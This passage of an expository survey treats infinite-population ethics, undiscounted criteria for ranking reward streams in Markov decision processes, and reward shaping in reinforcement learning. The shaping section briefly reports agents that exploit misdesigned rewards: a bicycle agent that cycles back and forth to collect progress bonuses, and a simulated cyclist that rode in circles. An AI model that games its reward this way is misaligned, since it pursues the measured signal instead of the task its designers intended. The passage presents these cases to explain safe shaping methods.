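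It follows that (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …) stay unranked even if one person in the first stream gets an extra million. The argument uses only translation invariance, so the theorem remains true if we assume that condition instead of Quasi-Independence.

Goodman and Lederman describe Quasi-Independence as significantly weaker than the independence axiom of expected-utility theory, because it takes us from a ranking of two streams to a ranking of their mixtures, but not back. For these streams, however, we can also get back from the mixtures to the streams. If ½u + ½z is at least as good as ½v + ½z, then by translation invariance ½(u − v) is at least as good as the zero stream. Adding two copies of ½(u − v) shows that u − v is also at least as good as the zero stream, so u is at least as good as v. For other mixtures, we add more copies and then mix the result with the zero stream.

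Goodman and Lederman do give up Sum, and without it their axioms don't guarantee that a ranking compares many streams. The person-by-person rule satisfies all three axioms but doesn't rank (2, 0, 0, …) against (0, 1, 0, …). Their axioms set an upper limit on what a ranking can compare, while Lauwers and Vallentyne's principles set a lower limit. For streams with finitely many values, the gains-and-losses rule is both the upper and the lower limit.

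Without Quasi-Independence or translation invariance, a ranking can compare more streams. For example, it could order streams first by the highest level that infinitely many people have, and use gains and losses only to break ties. This ranking satisfies strong Pareto and permutation invariance, and it puts (2, 0, 2, 0, …) above (0, 1, 0, 1, …). But adding (0, 3, 0, 3, …) to both gives (2, 3, 2, 3, …) and (0, 4, 0, 4, …), and the second stream now ranks higher.

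The theorem also fails for streams with infinitely many different values. Suppose a change gives 1 to infinitely many people and takes 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … from others. The losses sum to infinity, so the gains-and-losses rule doesn't rank the two streams. Goodman and Lederman describe a ranking that satisfies all three axioms and places the changed stream higher, because infinitely many people gain at least 1, while for any positive amount, only finitely many people lose at least that much. They leave open whether a largest ranking exists for all streams.

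### Keeping sameness of pattern

Someone who saw only the talents in the infinite team, and not who had them, could not tell whether the training had taken place. *Change the labels, undo infinitely good improvements*, a forum post, uses this to object to strong Pareto. Relabelling people should not undo a genuine improvement, but if people's utilities are all the whole numbers and everyone gains 1, relabelling restores the original list.

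But relabelling people doesn't take away anyone's gain. The person who had 0 now has 1, whatever label we give them. Lauwers and Vallentyne add that if two finite worlds have the same pattern of values, no pairing makes every location in one better off than its partner in the other. In infinite worlds, one pairing can match every value exactly while another shows a gain everywhere, so an exact match is not good evidence that the two worlds are equally good. If the same people exist in both, the obvious pairing is each person with themselves.

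The case for sameness of pattern is stronger when the two options contain different people. Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2020), in *Treating future people impartially implies avoiding future lives with low well-being*, point out that climate policies affect who will be born. We could number the people in each future by date of birth and subtract one stream from the other, but the differences would not be anyone's gains or losses. They would also depend on the numbering. If we renumber the people in one copy of (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and subtract the other copy, the result can be a gain of 1 for one person or a loss of 1. Translation invariance requires a difference stream, and here we have no better reason to use one than any other.

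Asheim and colleagues therefore keep sameness of pattern, which they call "strong anonymity", and weaken strong Pareto. This has a high price. In (1, 0, 1, 0, …), raising one person from 0 to 1 leaves the pattern the same, so it achieves nothing. They add four axioms:

- Raising people's welfare never makes a stream worse.
- The ranking is continuous.
- A gain for a worse-off person can justify a loss for a better-off one, if the loss is small enough.
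- If adding one person at some level of welfare is acceptable, so is adding infinitely many at that level.

It follows that (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …) are exactly as good as the zero stream. Raising one person's welfare can matter only if that person is below the *limit inferior*, the lowest level around which infinitely many people's welfare clusters. Adding people to an infinite population never improves it. Asheim and colleagues admit that this may seem "a bitter pill to swallow", but they think it can be reasonable on reflection. They conclude that climate policy should prevent future lives with low well-being.

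Translation invariance would make these conclusions even harder to accept. The stream (1, 0, 1, 0, …) is exactly as good as a stream of zeros, and so is its rearrangement (0, 1, 0, 1, …). By translation invariance, their sum, (1, 1, 1, 1, …), is also no better than zeros, so a gain for everyone would be worthless. Rules that follow the limit inferior avoid this by violating translation invariance. Lauwers notes that the limit inferior is 0 for each stream but 1 for their sum.

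Asheim and colleagues accept that strong anonymity is less convincing when the same people exist whatever we choose. Even so, transitivity prevents us from using translation invariance to compare worlds with the same people and sameness of pattern to compare worlds with different people. Suppose world U has one person at each whole-number level of welfare, and in U′ the same people each have one unit more. World V has entirely different people, with one at each level. By sameness of pattern, V is exactly as good as both U and U′. By transitivity, U and U′ are then equally good, although everyone in U′ is better off.

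Anyone who ranks U′ above U must therefore deny that worlds with different people and the same pattern are always equally good. They could leave V unranked against both. Denying the principle is a real drawback, because in finite populations two worlds with the same pattern seem obviously equally good, whoever lives in them.

*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) also keeps the Pareto principle, but measures totals with hyperreal numbers. These include infinite numbers, and adding 1 to an infinite number gives a larger one, so (2, 1, 1, …) can have a total exactly 1 higher than (1, 1, 1, …). If every stream has such a total, and the total of two streams added together is the sum of their totals, then translation invariance follows and every pair of streams is comparable. However, rearranging infinitely many people can change a stream's value, so how we rank (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …)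 depends on how we arrange the people. *Evaluating the Infinite* also considers utility spread through infinite space, but acknowledges that the theory would need substantial further development to deal with space and time as relativity describes them.

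## Ranking endless streams in time without discounting

Dates, unlike people, have a natural order, so we can compare two endless streams by tracking how far one is ahead of the other as time passes. This settles some cases that the gains-and-losses rule leaves open. It also avoids discounting, which Frank Ramsey called "ethically indefensible" in 1928.

### Six criteria

Let d = u − v be the difference stream and let s_T = d1 + d2 + … + dT. Then s_T is the *lead* of u over v after date T. The lead is negative when u is behind.

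| Criterion | u is at least as good as v when |
|---|---|
| Basu–Mitra | the lead is at least 0 on some date, and u is never lower than v from that date on |
| Overtaking | the lead is at least 0 on every date from some date on |
| Catching-up | the lower limit of s_T is at least 0 |
| Average reward | the lower limit of s_T/T is at least 0 |
| Average overtaking | the lower limit of (s_1 + … + s_T)/T is at least 0 |
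| Limit-discounted | the lower limit of d1 + δd2 + δ²d3 + …, as δ rises to 1, is at least 0 |

The lower limit is the limit inferior from the previous section. It is at least 0 when the sequence eventually stays above any negative number we choose.

Each criterion depends on u and v only through d, so all six satisfy translation invariance. They also satisfy finite anonymity, because swapping the rewards of two dates changes the lead only until the later date. They satisfy stationarity as well, because putting the same reward at the start of both streams only delays the lead by one date.

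Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed overtaking in 1965 and David Gale proposed catching-up in 1967, both to compare plans for economic growth. Some authors, including Jonsson, use "overtaking" for the criterion labeled catching-up in the table. David Blackwell used the limit-discounted criterion, under another name, in 1962 to choose policies for long-running processes, and Arthur Veinott proposed average overtaking for the same purpose in 1966. Jonsson and Voorneveld introduced the limit-discounted criterion into welfare economics in 2018.

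A stream and its delayed copy show how the criteria differ. Let u = (1, ½, ¼, …) and v = (0, 1, ½, ¼, …). Both streams sum to 2, but u's running total is always higher than v's, by a gap that shrinks toward zero (1, ½, ¼, …). Overtaking therefore ranks u higher, while catching-up, average overtaking and the limit-discounted criterion rank the two equally. The Basu–Mitra criterion does not rank them, because u is lower than v on every date after the first but its running total stays higher.

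Suppose instead that u has a reward of 1 on dates 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and 0 otherwise, and that v is again its delayed copy. The lead is 1 on those dates and 0 on all others. Catching-up ranks u higher because u is never behind and is ahead on infinitely many dates. The limit-discounted criterion ranks the two equally because the share of dates on which u is ahead tends to 0. This criterion can therefore turn a strict preference into a tie, but it never reverses one. Jonsson and Voorneveld prove that if overtaking or catching-up ranks one stream at least as high as another, the limit-discounted criterion does too.

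The average-reward criterion violates strong Pareto. Any lead in total reward that stays bounded shrinks to zero when we divide it by the number of periods T and let T grow, so the criterion ranks (1000, 0, 0, …) no higher than a stream of zeros.

### Markov decision processes

A *Markov decision process* describes an agent that acts repeatedly in a changing situation. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for taking each action in each state, and the probability that doing so leads to each possible next state. These probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached the current state. The process is finite if it has finitely many states and actions.

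A policy is *stationary* if the action depends only on the state and not on the date.

Suppose a machine is broken. A quick repair costs 3 and always works, while a slow one costs 1 and works with probability ½. If the repair fails, the agent can try again on the next date. Once working, the machine never breaks again and earns 2 on every date. Always choosing the quick repair gives (−3, 2, 2, 2, …). Always choosing the slow repair gives expected rewards of −1, 0.5, 1.25, 1.625, …, approaching 2. The quick repair's lead in cumulative expected reward is −2, then −0.5, then 0.25, and it approaches 1. Five of the criteria therefore favour the quick repair. The average-reward criterion ranks the two policies equally, because both earn 2 per date in the long run.

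This comparison replaces random rewards with their expected values. In *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes* (2022), the published version of the 2020 preprint, Jonsson notes that the same simplification means his framework cannot describe risk-averse agents.

A policy is optimal if, from every starting state, its stream is at least as good as the stream of any other policy. An optimal policy may therefore fail to exist simply because a criterion leaves two streams unranked. Jonsson shows this with a process that has three states and no randomness, adapted from a 1968 paper by Denardo and Miller. From the starting state, the agent can go to state A and receive 2, or go to state B and receive c. After that it alternates between A and B whatever it does, receiving 0 when it moves from A to B and 2 when it moves from B to A. The two options are

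u = (2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …) and v = (c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …).

The stream v is u delayed by one date, with c inserted at the front. After each date, u's cumulative lead over v alternates between 2 − c and −c. If c is between 0 and 2, u is ahead after every odd date and behind after every even date, so neither overtaking nor catching-up ranks the two. The lead averages 1 − c, so average overtaking ranks u higher when c is below 1.

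| Criterion | Verdict on u against v |
|---|---|
| Basu–Mitra | none, whatever c is |
| Overtaking and catching-up | u if c ≤ 0, v if c ≥ 2, none in between |
| Average reward | equally good, whatever c is |
| Average overtaking and limit-discounted | u if c < 1, v if c > 1, equally good if c = 1 |

An agent that discounts by δ finds u better by 2/(1 + δ) − c, so it is indifferent when c = 2/(1 + δ). This value of c is about 1.053 for δ = 0.9 and about 1.005 for δ = 0.99, and it approaches 1 as δ rises to 1.

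We could instead call a policy optimal if no other policy is strictly better, as growth economists often do. With overtaking or catching-up, both choices are then optimal for every c between 0 and 2. But this gives the agent no reason to treat a c of 1.99 differently from a c of 0.01 when deciding whether to accept the delay.

Averaging the lead makes sense if the process may end. Suppose the agent knows that the process will stop on some distant date but doesn't know which. If it stops after an odd date, the agent gains 2 − c by choosing u, and if it stops after an even date, the agent loses c. When both are equally likely, the expected gain is 1 − c. Average overtaking treats every stopping date up to a distant horizon as equally likely. The limit-discounted criterion corresponds to a small probability 1 − δ of stopping after each date. The process then reaches date t with probability δ^(t−1),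 so the expected gain is d1 + δd2 + δ²d3 + …. This supports the two criteria for a risk-neutral agent in a very long process, but they need another justification if the process never ends.

### Delaying the lead

Jonsson and Voorneveld provide one, which depends on translation invariance. Let s = (s_1, s_2, s_3, …) be the stream of leads, and let (0, s) be the same stream delayed by one date. The lead changes by d_t on date t, so

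u − v = s − (0, s).

Translation invariance therefore implies that u is at least as good as v exactly when s is at least as good as (0, s). This step requires s to be bounded, because the ranking covers only bounded streams.

In the example with c = 0.5, the stream s is (1.5, −0.5, 1.5, −0.5, …) and the delayed stream (0, s) is (0, 1.5, −0.5, 1.5, …). Subtracting (0, s) from s gives (1.5, −2, 2, −2, …), which equals u − v. To compare u with v, we therefore only need to know whether delaying s by one date, with nothing in return, is a loss.

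Without translation invariance, a ranking could favour both u over v and (0, s) over s. The rewards in s are accumulated differences, which the agent never receives on any single date, so only translation invariance connects the two comparisons.

### What a delay costs

Under Jonsson and Voorneveld's *compensation principle*, if a stream u has a long-run average ū, then (ū, u) is exactly as good as u. An agent should therefore accept a one-date delay of the whole stream if the agent receives the stream's average reward on the date left empty.

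Strong Pareto implies that putting a smaller reward in front of a constant stream makes the stream worse. If every reward is 5, putting 4 in front lowers the reward on the first date and leaves the rest unchanged.

Delaying the stream (2, 0, 2, 0, …) twice, by one period each time, gives (0, 0, 2, 0, 2, …). This is the original stream without its first reward, so the two delays together lower its value by 2. Stationarity and translation invariance imply that each delay lowers the value by the same amount, if that amount is definite. Each delay therefore lowers it by 1, which is the stream's average.

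Jonsson and Voorneveld generalise this argument. Suppose a ranking satisfies strong Pareto, finite anonymity, stationarity and translation invariance, and u eventually repeats. Then (c, u) can be exactly as good as u only if c is the average of u. They extend this to some other streams by adding a *truncation* axiom, which says that u is at least as good as v if, for every sufficiently large n, u is better than v when all rewards after date n are replaced with zeros. The extension covers streams in which every long enough stretch has an average close to ū, wherever it begins.

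The compensation principle goes further than these results in two ways. It covers streams such as (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, …), which has an average of ½ but contains ever longer stretches of zeros. More importantly, it asserts that the right compensation exists, while the axioms determine only what it would be if it did. Catching-up satisfies all of the axioms, but no value of c makes (2, 0, 2, 0, …) exactly as good as its delayed copy with c in front. Someone who doubts that a delay can be exactly compensated can therefore accept the other axioms and reject the principle.

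By the principle, if s has an average s̄, then s is exactly as good as (s̄, s). So s is at least as good as (0, s) exactly when (s̄, s) is at least as good as (0, s), which by strong Pareto holds exactly when s̄ is at least 0. The sign of the average lead therefore determines how u and v rank. Georg Frobenius proved in 1880 that when the leads have an average, the discounted sums of d approach that average as δ rises to 1, so the limit-discounted criterion ranks u and v the same way.

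If one stream has a higher long-run average than the other, its lead grows without limit, so we cannot apply the principle directly. Suppose u = (0, 3, 3, 3, …) and v = (5, 2, 2, 2, …). The lead of u reaches 10 after date 16. If we lower u by 1 on every later date, the lead stays at 10, so the principle ranks the lowered stream above v. Strong Pareto ranks u above the lowered stream, so u is better than v.

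Jonsson and Voorneveld conclude that strong Pareto, translation invariance and the compensation principle characterise the limit-discounted criterion on all pairs of streams whose difference has a finite sum or eventually repeats. Any ranking that satisfies the three axioms agrees with the criterion on these pairs. The theorem doesn't assume finite anonymity or stationarity.

The table shows where the six criteria differ. "Finite sums decide" means that when the difference stream has a finite sum, u is at least as good as v exactly when that sum is at least 0.

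| Criterion | Strong Pareto | Finite sums decide | Truncation | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basu–Mitra | yes | no | no | no |
| Overtaking | yes | no | yes | no |
| Catching-up | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Average reward | no | no | yes | yes |
| Average overtaking | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Limit-discounted | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The average-reward criterion satisfies the last two conditions too easily. It treats all streams that end in zeros as equally good, so the truncation condition never applies. It also treats (c, u) and u as equally good for every c, not only when c is the average of u.

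### Jonsson's theorems

Jonsson uses the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a standard result about matrices, to show that every stationary policy in a finite process produces a repeating stream plus one with a finite sum. The slow repair, for example, gives (2, 2, 2, …) plus (−3, −1.5, −0.75, …). If two such streams have the same long-run average, the lead of one over the other is a repeating stream plus a convergent one. The lead therefore has an average, and the compensation principle applies to it.

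Jonsson proves three theorems about streams from stationary policies.

1. Suppose a ranking satisfies strong Pareto, finite anonymity, truncation, stationarity and translation invariance. If a policy is optimal among stationary policies under this ranking, it is also optimal among them under average overtaking.
2. Suppose the ranking also compares every pair of these streams and satisfies a continuity axiom. The axiom implies that if u would be at least as good as v with any extra amount, however small, on the first date, then u is already at least as good as v. The ranking then coincides with average overtaking on these streams.
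3. Strong Pareto, translation invariance and the compensation principle are enough for the conclusion of the second theorem.

The first theorem doesn't guarantee that an optimal policy exists. Catching-up satisfies its five axioms but has no optimal policy in the three-state example when c is between 0 and 2. The other two theorems do guarantee one, because average overtaking always has an optimal stationary policy in a finite process. Veinott conjectured this, and Denardo and Miller (1968) proved it in *An Optimality Condition for Discrete Dynamic Programming with no Discounting*. Lippman (1969) showed in *Criterion Equivalence in Discrete Dynamic Programming* that average overtaking and the limit-discounted criterion have the same optimal policies in finite processes.

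Jonsson says he added the second theorem's two extra axioms out of necessity, not for any normative or economic reason. The case for average overtaking therefore depends mainly on the third theorem, and hence on whether every delay causes a precise loss.

The first theorem fails without translation invariance. Cubing each reward and then applying catching-up gives a ranking that satisfies the other four axioms, but it puts (3, 0, 0, …) above (2, 2, 0, …), because 27 is more than 8 + 8. Average overtaking ranks them the other way. The theorem also fails without stationarity. An agent that looks at the lead only on even dates would choose v in the three-state example for any positive c, even 0.01. Jonsson couldn't find a similar counterexample for truncation, so that axiom may be unnecessary.

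He also leaves open whether the first theorem holds when the agent may choose any policy, including ones that depend on the date. His appendix gives a result in the other direction that covers all policies and any number of states or actions. It assumes strong Pareto, translation invariance and a version of the compensation principle for streams whose running average never settles down. This version sets the compensation at the highest level to which the running average keeps returning, and requires the agent to find it sufficient. Any policy that is optimal under average overtaking is then optimal under every ranking that satisfies these conditions, though the result doesn't show that such a policy exists.

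### Streams that stay unranked

The limit-discounted criterion is not complete. Jonsson and Voorneveld take a stream a from earlier work on discounted and undiscounted averages. For every whole number k, it has 0 from date k! to date 2k! − 1, where k! is the product 1 × 2 × … × k, and it has 1 on all other dates. Let u = a − (0, a). Then u's lead over the zero stream on each date equals that date's entry in a. The running average of the lead repeatedly falls to about ½ and rises back towards 1. The discounted sum of u fluctuates less, between about ¾ and 1. The limit-discounted criterion therefore cannot rank u against (0.8, 0, 0, …). It ranks u above (0.6, 0, 0, …), but average overtaking doesn't rank those two.

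Any formula that ranks every pair of streams must give up another condition. As Asheim and colleagues report, William Zame and Luc Lauwers showed that nobody can explicitly describe a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity. Jonsson adds that this is true even for streams of only 0s and 1s. The complete rankings mentioned in the previous section therefore don't give the agent a rule to follow.

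Nakamura (2025), in *Impartial utilitarianism on infinite utility streams*, keeps completeness and continuity and weakens strong Pareto instead. His version requires ranking one stream above another only when it is higher on every date by at least some fixed amount. Together with finite anonymity, weak forms of translation invariance and other axioms, this implies that streams that have a long-run average are ranked by it. One of these weak forms applies only when the common stream is nonzero on a single date, and another applies only to streams that repeat.

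Many bounded streams have no long-run average. If a stream has 1 for one date, 0 for two dates, 1 for four dates, 0 for eight dates and so on, its running average keeps moving between about ⅓ and ⅔. Nakamura shows that if we extend the ranking to all bounded streams and require full translation invariance, the axioms set upper and lower bounds on each stream's value but generally don't determine a single value.

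His change to the Pareto condition, which he describes as slight, matters a great deal for a choice between policies. A gain on any finite number of dates does not change the average, so an agent in the three-state example would have no reason to take v even if c were a million.

### The order of the dates

All the criteria except Basu–Mitra's depend on the order in which rewards arrive. Asheim and colleagues compare x = (1.5, 0, 1, 0, 1, …) with y = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) and then reorder both streams in the same way. The table gives the lead of x over y in each case.

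| Order of the dates | Lead of x | Overtaking | Limit-discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5, … | x is better | x is better by 1 |
| Each odd date swapped with the next even date | −1, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, … | no verdict | equally good |
| Date 2 moved to the front, other even dates two places earlier, odd dates two places later | −1, −2, −0.5, −1.5, −0.5, −1.5, … | y is better | y is better by 1 |

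Finite anonymity doesn't prevent this, because it covers only swaps between finitely many dates. A criterion can therefore treat any two dates equally and still reach a conclusion that depends on the order of all the dates.

Asheim and colleagues argue that the order shouldn't matter if we want to treat all generations equally. They also point out that the people within one generation have no natural order. Their criterion leaves x and y unranked, but it ranks (1, ½, ¼, …) above (−1, 1, ½, ¼, …) because the differences between those two streams sum to 1 in any order. The Basu–Mitra criterion cannot rank that pair.

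Letting the order of rewards matter is easier to defend for a single agent that receives them one after another. If the process may stop, the agent is more likely to receive early rewards than late ones, so moving infinitely many rewards later changes what it can expect to receive. If the process is certain never to stop, this reason no longer applies, and the defense must rely on the compensation principle. That principle already assumes that order matters, since it makes (1, 0, 1, 0, …) better than (0, 1, 0, 1, …) by ½.

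### Do finite processes cover every practical choice?

*Big Advance in Infinite Ethics*, a forum post about Jonsson's preprint, suggests that an agent may not need to compare any streams that his theorems don't cover. A person's brain has finitely many neurons, so they can plausibly be in only finitely many states during any period. Only streams that arise from finite decision processes would then matter in practice.

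Any fixed discount factor δ below 1 makes everything after some date negligible, which is one objection to discounting in the comments. The objection doesn't apply to the limit-discounted criterion, because a stream that is slightly worse for a while and then better by a fixed amount forever wins once δ is close enough to 1.

The argument from the brain has a more serious gap, because the state in a decision process must include everything that affects future rewards, and most of that is outside the agent's head. Suppose a fund grows by 1 on every date until the agent withdraws all of it, which the agent can do only once. Withdrawing one date later is always better, but never withdrawing gives nothing, so no policy is optimal under any ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity. The agent's mind can be as simple as we like, but the process has infinitely many states because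 the fund can reach any size. If the fund stopped growing at some limit, it would be optimal to wait until then and withdraw it.

Flynn's *Conditions for the Equivalence of Optimality Criteria in Dynamic Programming* showed that Blackwell's and Veinott's approaches, which are equivalent when there are finitely many states, are not equivalent when there are infinitely many. An agent in a process with infinitely many states may therefore have to choose between the limit-discounted criterion and average overtaking.

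Even a finite process can produce unranked streams if the policy depends on the date. Suppose a process has one state and four actions, which pay −1, 0, 0.8 and 1. By following a schedule, the agent can produce both the factorial stream u and (0.8, 0, 0, …), which the limit-discounted criterion cannot rank against each other. The agent can still find the best policy, since taking the action that pays 1 on every date is better than either, but the missing ranking matters to someone who has to choose between two given schedules.

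The claim is most convincing when the agent and its surroundings together have finitely many states and follow fixed rules. An agent with finite memory cannot follow the factorial schedule, because it would have to count ever higher. If we include its memory in the state, its policy becomes stationary, and Jonsson's theorems apply to the resulting stream.

The post's main caveat is that its claim requires the rewards to stay fixed. We might learn, for example, that insects are more conscious than we thought and that their suffering therefore matters more. A commenter suggests making what the agent has learned part of the state. But an agent that updates probabilities can pass through infinitely many different beliefs, so the enlarged process may have infinitely many states.

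The post also expresses the hope that the limit-discounted criterion, or something similar, will rank any two streams that a computer program could generate. Jonsson and Voorneveld's example rules this out for the limit-discounted criterion itself, since a short program can generate the factorial stream. A commenter reports a proof that no computable procedure can both rank all infinite sequences of whole numbers and respect the Pareto principle.

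Finally, the agent may still be able to decide when it is unsure whether the world is finite in the required sense. Suppose it gives a 1% probability to a world in which its two options are the factorial stream and (0.8, 0, 0, …). As δ rises to 1, the discounted difference between them stays between about −0.05 and 0.2, so this world changes the expected difference by at most 0.002. If the first option is better by 0.1 in the finite world, it is better overall. But if the discounted difference in the other world alternates between ever larger gains and losses, even a tiny probability of that world can leave the two options unranked.

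## Changing the reward function in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program in a Markov decision process learns by trial and error to maximise its expected return, the expected discounted sum of its rewards. Its designer writes the reward function, which sets the reward for each action in each state, and may want to change it to make the task easier to learn. If a change adds the same stream to every policy's rewards, it raises every expected return equally, so the best policy stays the same.

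But a designer usually can't add a stream directly. They can only attach rewards to particular states and actions, and the policy determines which of those rewards the program receives. A robot that gets a bonus of 1 whenever it enters the kitchen gets nothing extra if it stays in the hall. A change to the reward function is therefore sure to be harmless only if it gives every policy the same extra stream, or extra streams of equal value.

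### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose the designer adds c to every reward. If the task never ends, this adds the stream (c, c, c, …) to every policy's rewards, so every return rises by c + γc + γ²c + …, which is c/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and c = 1, this is 10. The ranking of policies doesn't change, nor would it under the undiscounted criteria of the previous section.

If the task can end, policies may take different numbers of steps. Suppose there is no discounting, and one policy finishes in one step and earns 1, while another takes three steps and earns 2 in total. The longer policy is better until the designer subtracts 1 per step, which leaves the short policy with 0 and the long one with −1. This doesn't violate translation invariance, because the designer has added different streams to the two options, (−1, 0, 0) to the short one and (−1, −1, −1) to the long one.

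Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, give the example of a grid in which each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. The best policy takes the shortest route. If the designer adds 1 to every reward, all the rewards become zero and every policy is equally good. If the designer adds 2, the agent does best by never reaching the goal.

One remedy is to make the task endless. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, trained simulated robots on tasks that normally end when the robot falls over. In the endless version, a robot that is about to fall receives a penalty of 10, returns to its starting position and carries on. If a constant is added to the reward, every policy then receives it on every step.

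But this also changes the task, because what happens after a fall now affects the total reward the robot is trained to maximize. A simulated humanoid trained on the endless version with TD3, a standard learning algorithm, returned to the start about 112 times in 10,000 steps and earned a reward of 7.92 per step. A humanoid trained only to do well until its first fall returned 0.4 times on average and earned 5.67 per step. In most comparisons, the endless version produced faster, riskier movement.

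### Potential-based shaping

Designers often add rewards for progress so that the program doesn't have to find a distant goal by luck, but these rewards can draw it away from the goal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a bicycle that moves back and forth along a row of four positions. The reward is −1 for each move and 100 for moving from the far end to the goal. If the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal, a forward move gives 2 and a backward move still gives −1. The bicycle gains 1 every time it goes forward and back, so it should put off reaching the goal for as long as possible. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

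The bicycle would gain nothing by going back and forth if it had to return the 3 on each backward move. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalise this idea. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a run that starts in s_0, the discounted sum of these additions is

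[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + γ²[γΦ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)] + …

The potential of each state between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the run ends in a state with potential 0, the sum is −Φ(s_0), whatever route the agent took. In an endless task with bounded potentials, the last term shrinks to zero, so the sum is the same.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the potentials are 5 at the start, 10 at a halfway point and 0 at the goal. An agent that goes through the halfway point receives extra rewards of 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4 and then 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. An agent that goes straight to the goal receives an extra reward of 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5. The extra streams are therefore (4, −10) and (−5, 0), and both have a discounted value of −5.

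Shaping adds different streams, (4, −10) and (−5, 0), to the two options, so translation invariance alone doesn't show that shaping is harmless. The agent must also be indifferent between these two streams. If u is at least as good as v, then u + (4, −10) is at least as good as v + (4, −10), which is exactly as good as v + (−5, 0). The same steps in reverse prove the converse.

The indifference depends on the discount factor. If an agent with γ = 0.5 receives the same extra streams, (4, −10) is worth −1 and (−5, 0) is still worth −5, so the additions favour the halfway point by 4. The designer would have to recalculate the extra streams with γ = 0.5. The detour would then add (0, −10), which is worth −5 to this agent. An endless constant shift doesn't need to be recalculated, because it adds the same stream to every policy.

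Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the final potential must be 0 even if the designer stops a run after a fixed number of steps. If the run in the example stopped halfway with its potential still at 10, the agent would keep the 4 and the 10 would never be subtracted.

They also show that a constant shift of c is the same as giving every state a potential of c/(γ − 1). But when a task can end, the final state needs a potential of 0, so the last step must add c/(1 − γ) instead of c. With c = −1 and γ = 0.9, the last step adds −10, which equals the value of losing 1 on that step and on every later step, so the agent can't avoid the penalty by finishing early. Without discounting, the final adjustment would have to be infinite, so this correction isn't available.

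If the designer knows nothing about the task's original rewards or transitions, this kind of shaping is the only addition guaranteed not to change the best policy. Suppose an addition gives one route 1 more reward than another route between the same two states. In a task where the original rewards favour the other route by only 0.5, the addition would reverse the choice.

A designer who does know the task can change the reward in more ways without changing the best policy. For example, they can lower the reward for an action that is already worse than the best one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the transformations that preserve the set of best policies. Some of them change how the other policies rank, but shaping preserves the whole ranking because it lowers every policy's value by the same amount, Φ(s_0).

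### Rewards from outside events

A program that manages a mobile phone network might set the signal strength a phone needs to switch to another frequency band. If its reward is minus the percentage of users with low bandwidth, the reward depends heavily on how many people are using the network, which the program can't control.

Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, divide the state into an outside part x, such as customer demand, and an inside part e. The next value of x depends only on the current one. The next value of e can depend on x, e and the agent's action. If the reward is also a sum r_out(x) + r_in(e, x, action), then the highest expected return splits into

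V(e, x) = V_out(x) + V_in(e, x).

V_out is the same for every policy, so any policy that maximises the expected return from r_in alone also maximises the total.

The outside reward is a random common stream. The agent can ignore it, even if it is correlated with the agent's own reward, because an agent that maximises expected return has no reason to hedge. A risk-averse agent does have a reason, so it generally couldn't ignore the outside reward. Even with the outside reward removed, the agent may still need to consider the outside state. For example, a driver can't control traffic, but traffic may still affect which road is quicker.

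The theorem compares policies over a fixed number of steps. If a policy could end the task early, it would collect the outside reward fewer times, just as with a constant shift. In a route-planning example by Dietterich and colleagues, the reward for each move is the sum of one part that depends on the road and another that depends on the general level of traffic. The car can return from its destination to the start, so it continues to collect rewards even if it arrives early.

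The outside event must also add the same amount of reward whatever the agent does. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) describes inventory problems in which revenue depends on both demand and stock. Suppose each item sells for 1 and demand, which the shop can't influence, rises from 3 to 8. A shop with 5 items earns 2 more and a shop with 10 items earns 5 more, so the extra revenue depends on the shop's stock and is not a common stream.

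### Why the speed of learning can change

These results concern which policy is best, but adding a common stream can also make it easier or harder for a learning program to find that policy from a limited number of trials.

Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate of the return from each action in each state. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another at random.

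Suppose a program chooses repeatedly between two actions that give rewards of 1 and 2, considers only immediate rewards, and starts with an estimate of 0 for each action. If it first tries the action with reward 1, that action's estimate rises above 0, and the program repeats it until it tries the other action at random. If we subtract 3 from both rewards, they become −2 and −1. After the program tries the worse action, its estimate falls below 0. The other estimate is still 0, so the program tries the other action next. The rewards still differ by 1, but the program learns sooner which action is better.

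Lowering all the rewards thus has the same effect as starting with high estimates, which encourages the program to explore. Raising them encourages it to settle for the first acceptable action. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves more generally that a program given potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as one given only the original rewards but starting with each state's estimates higher by that state's potential.

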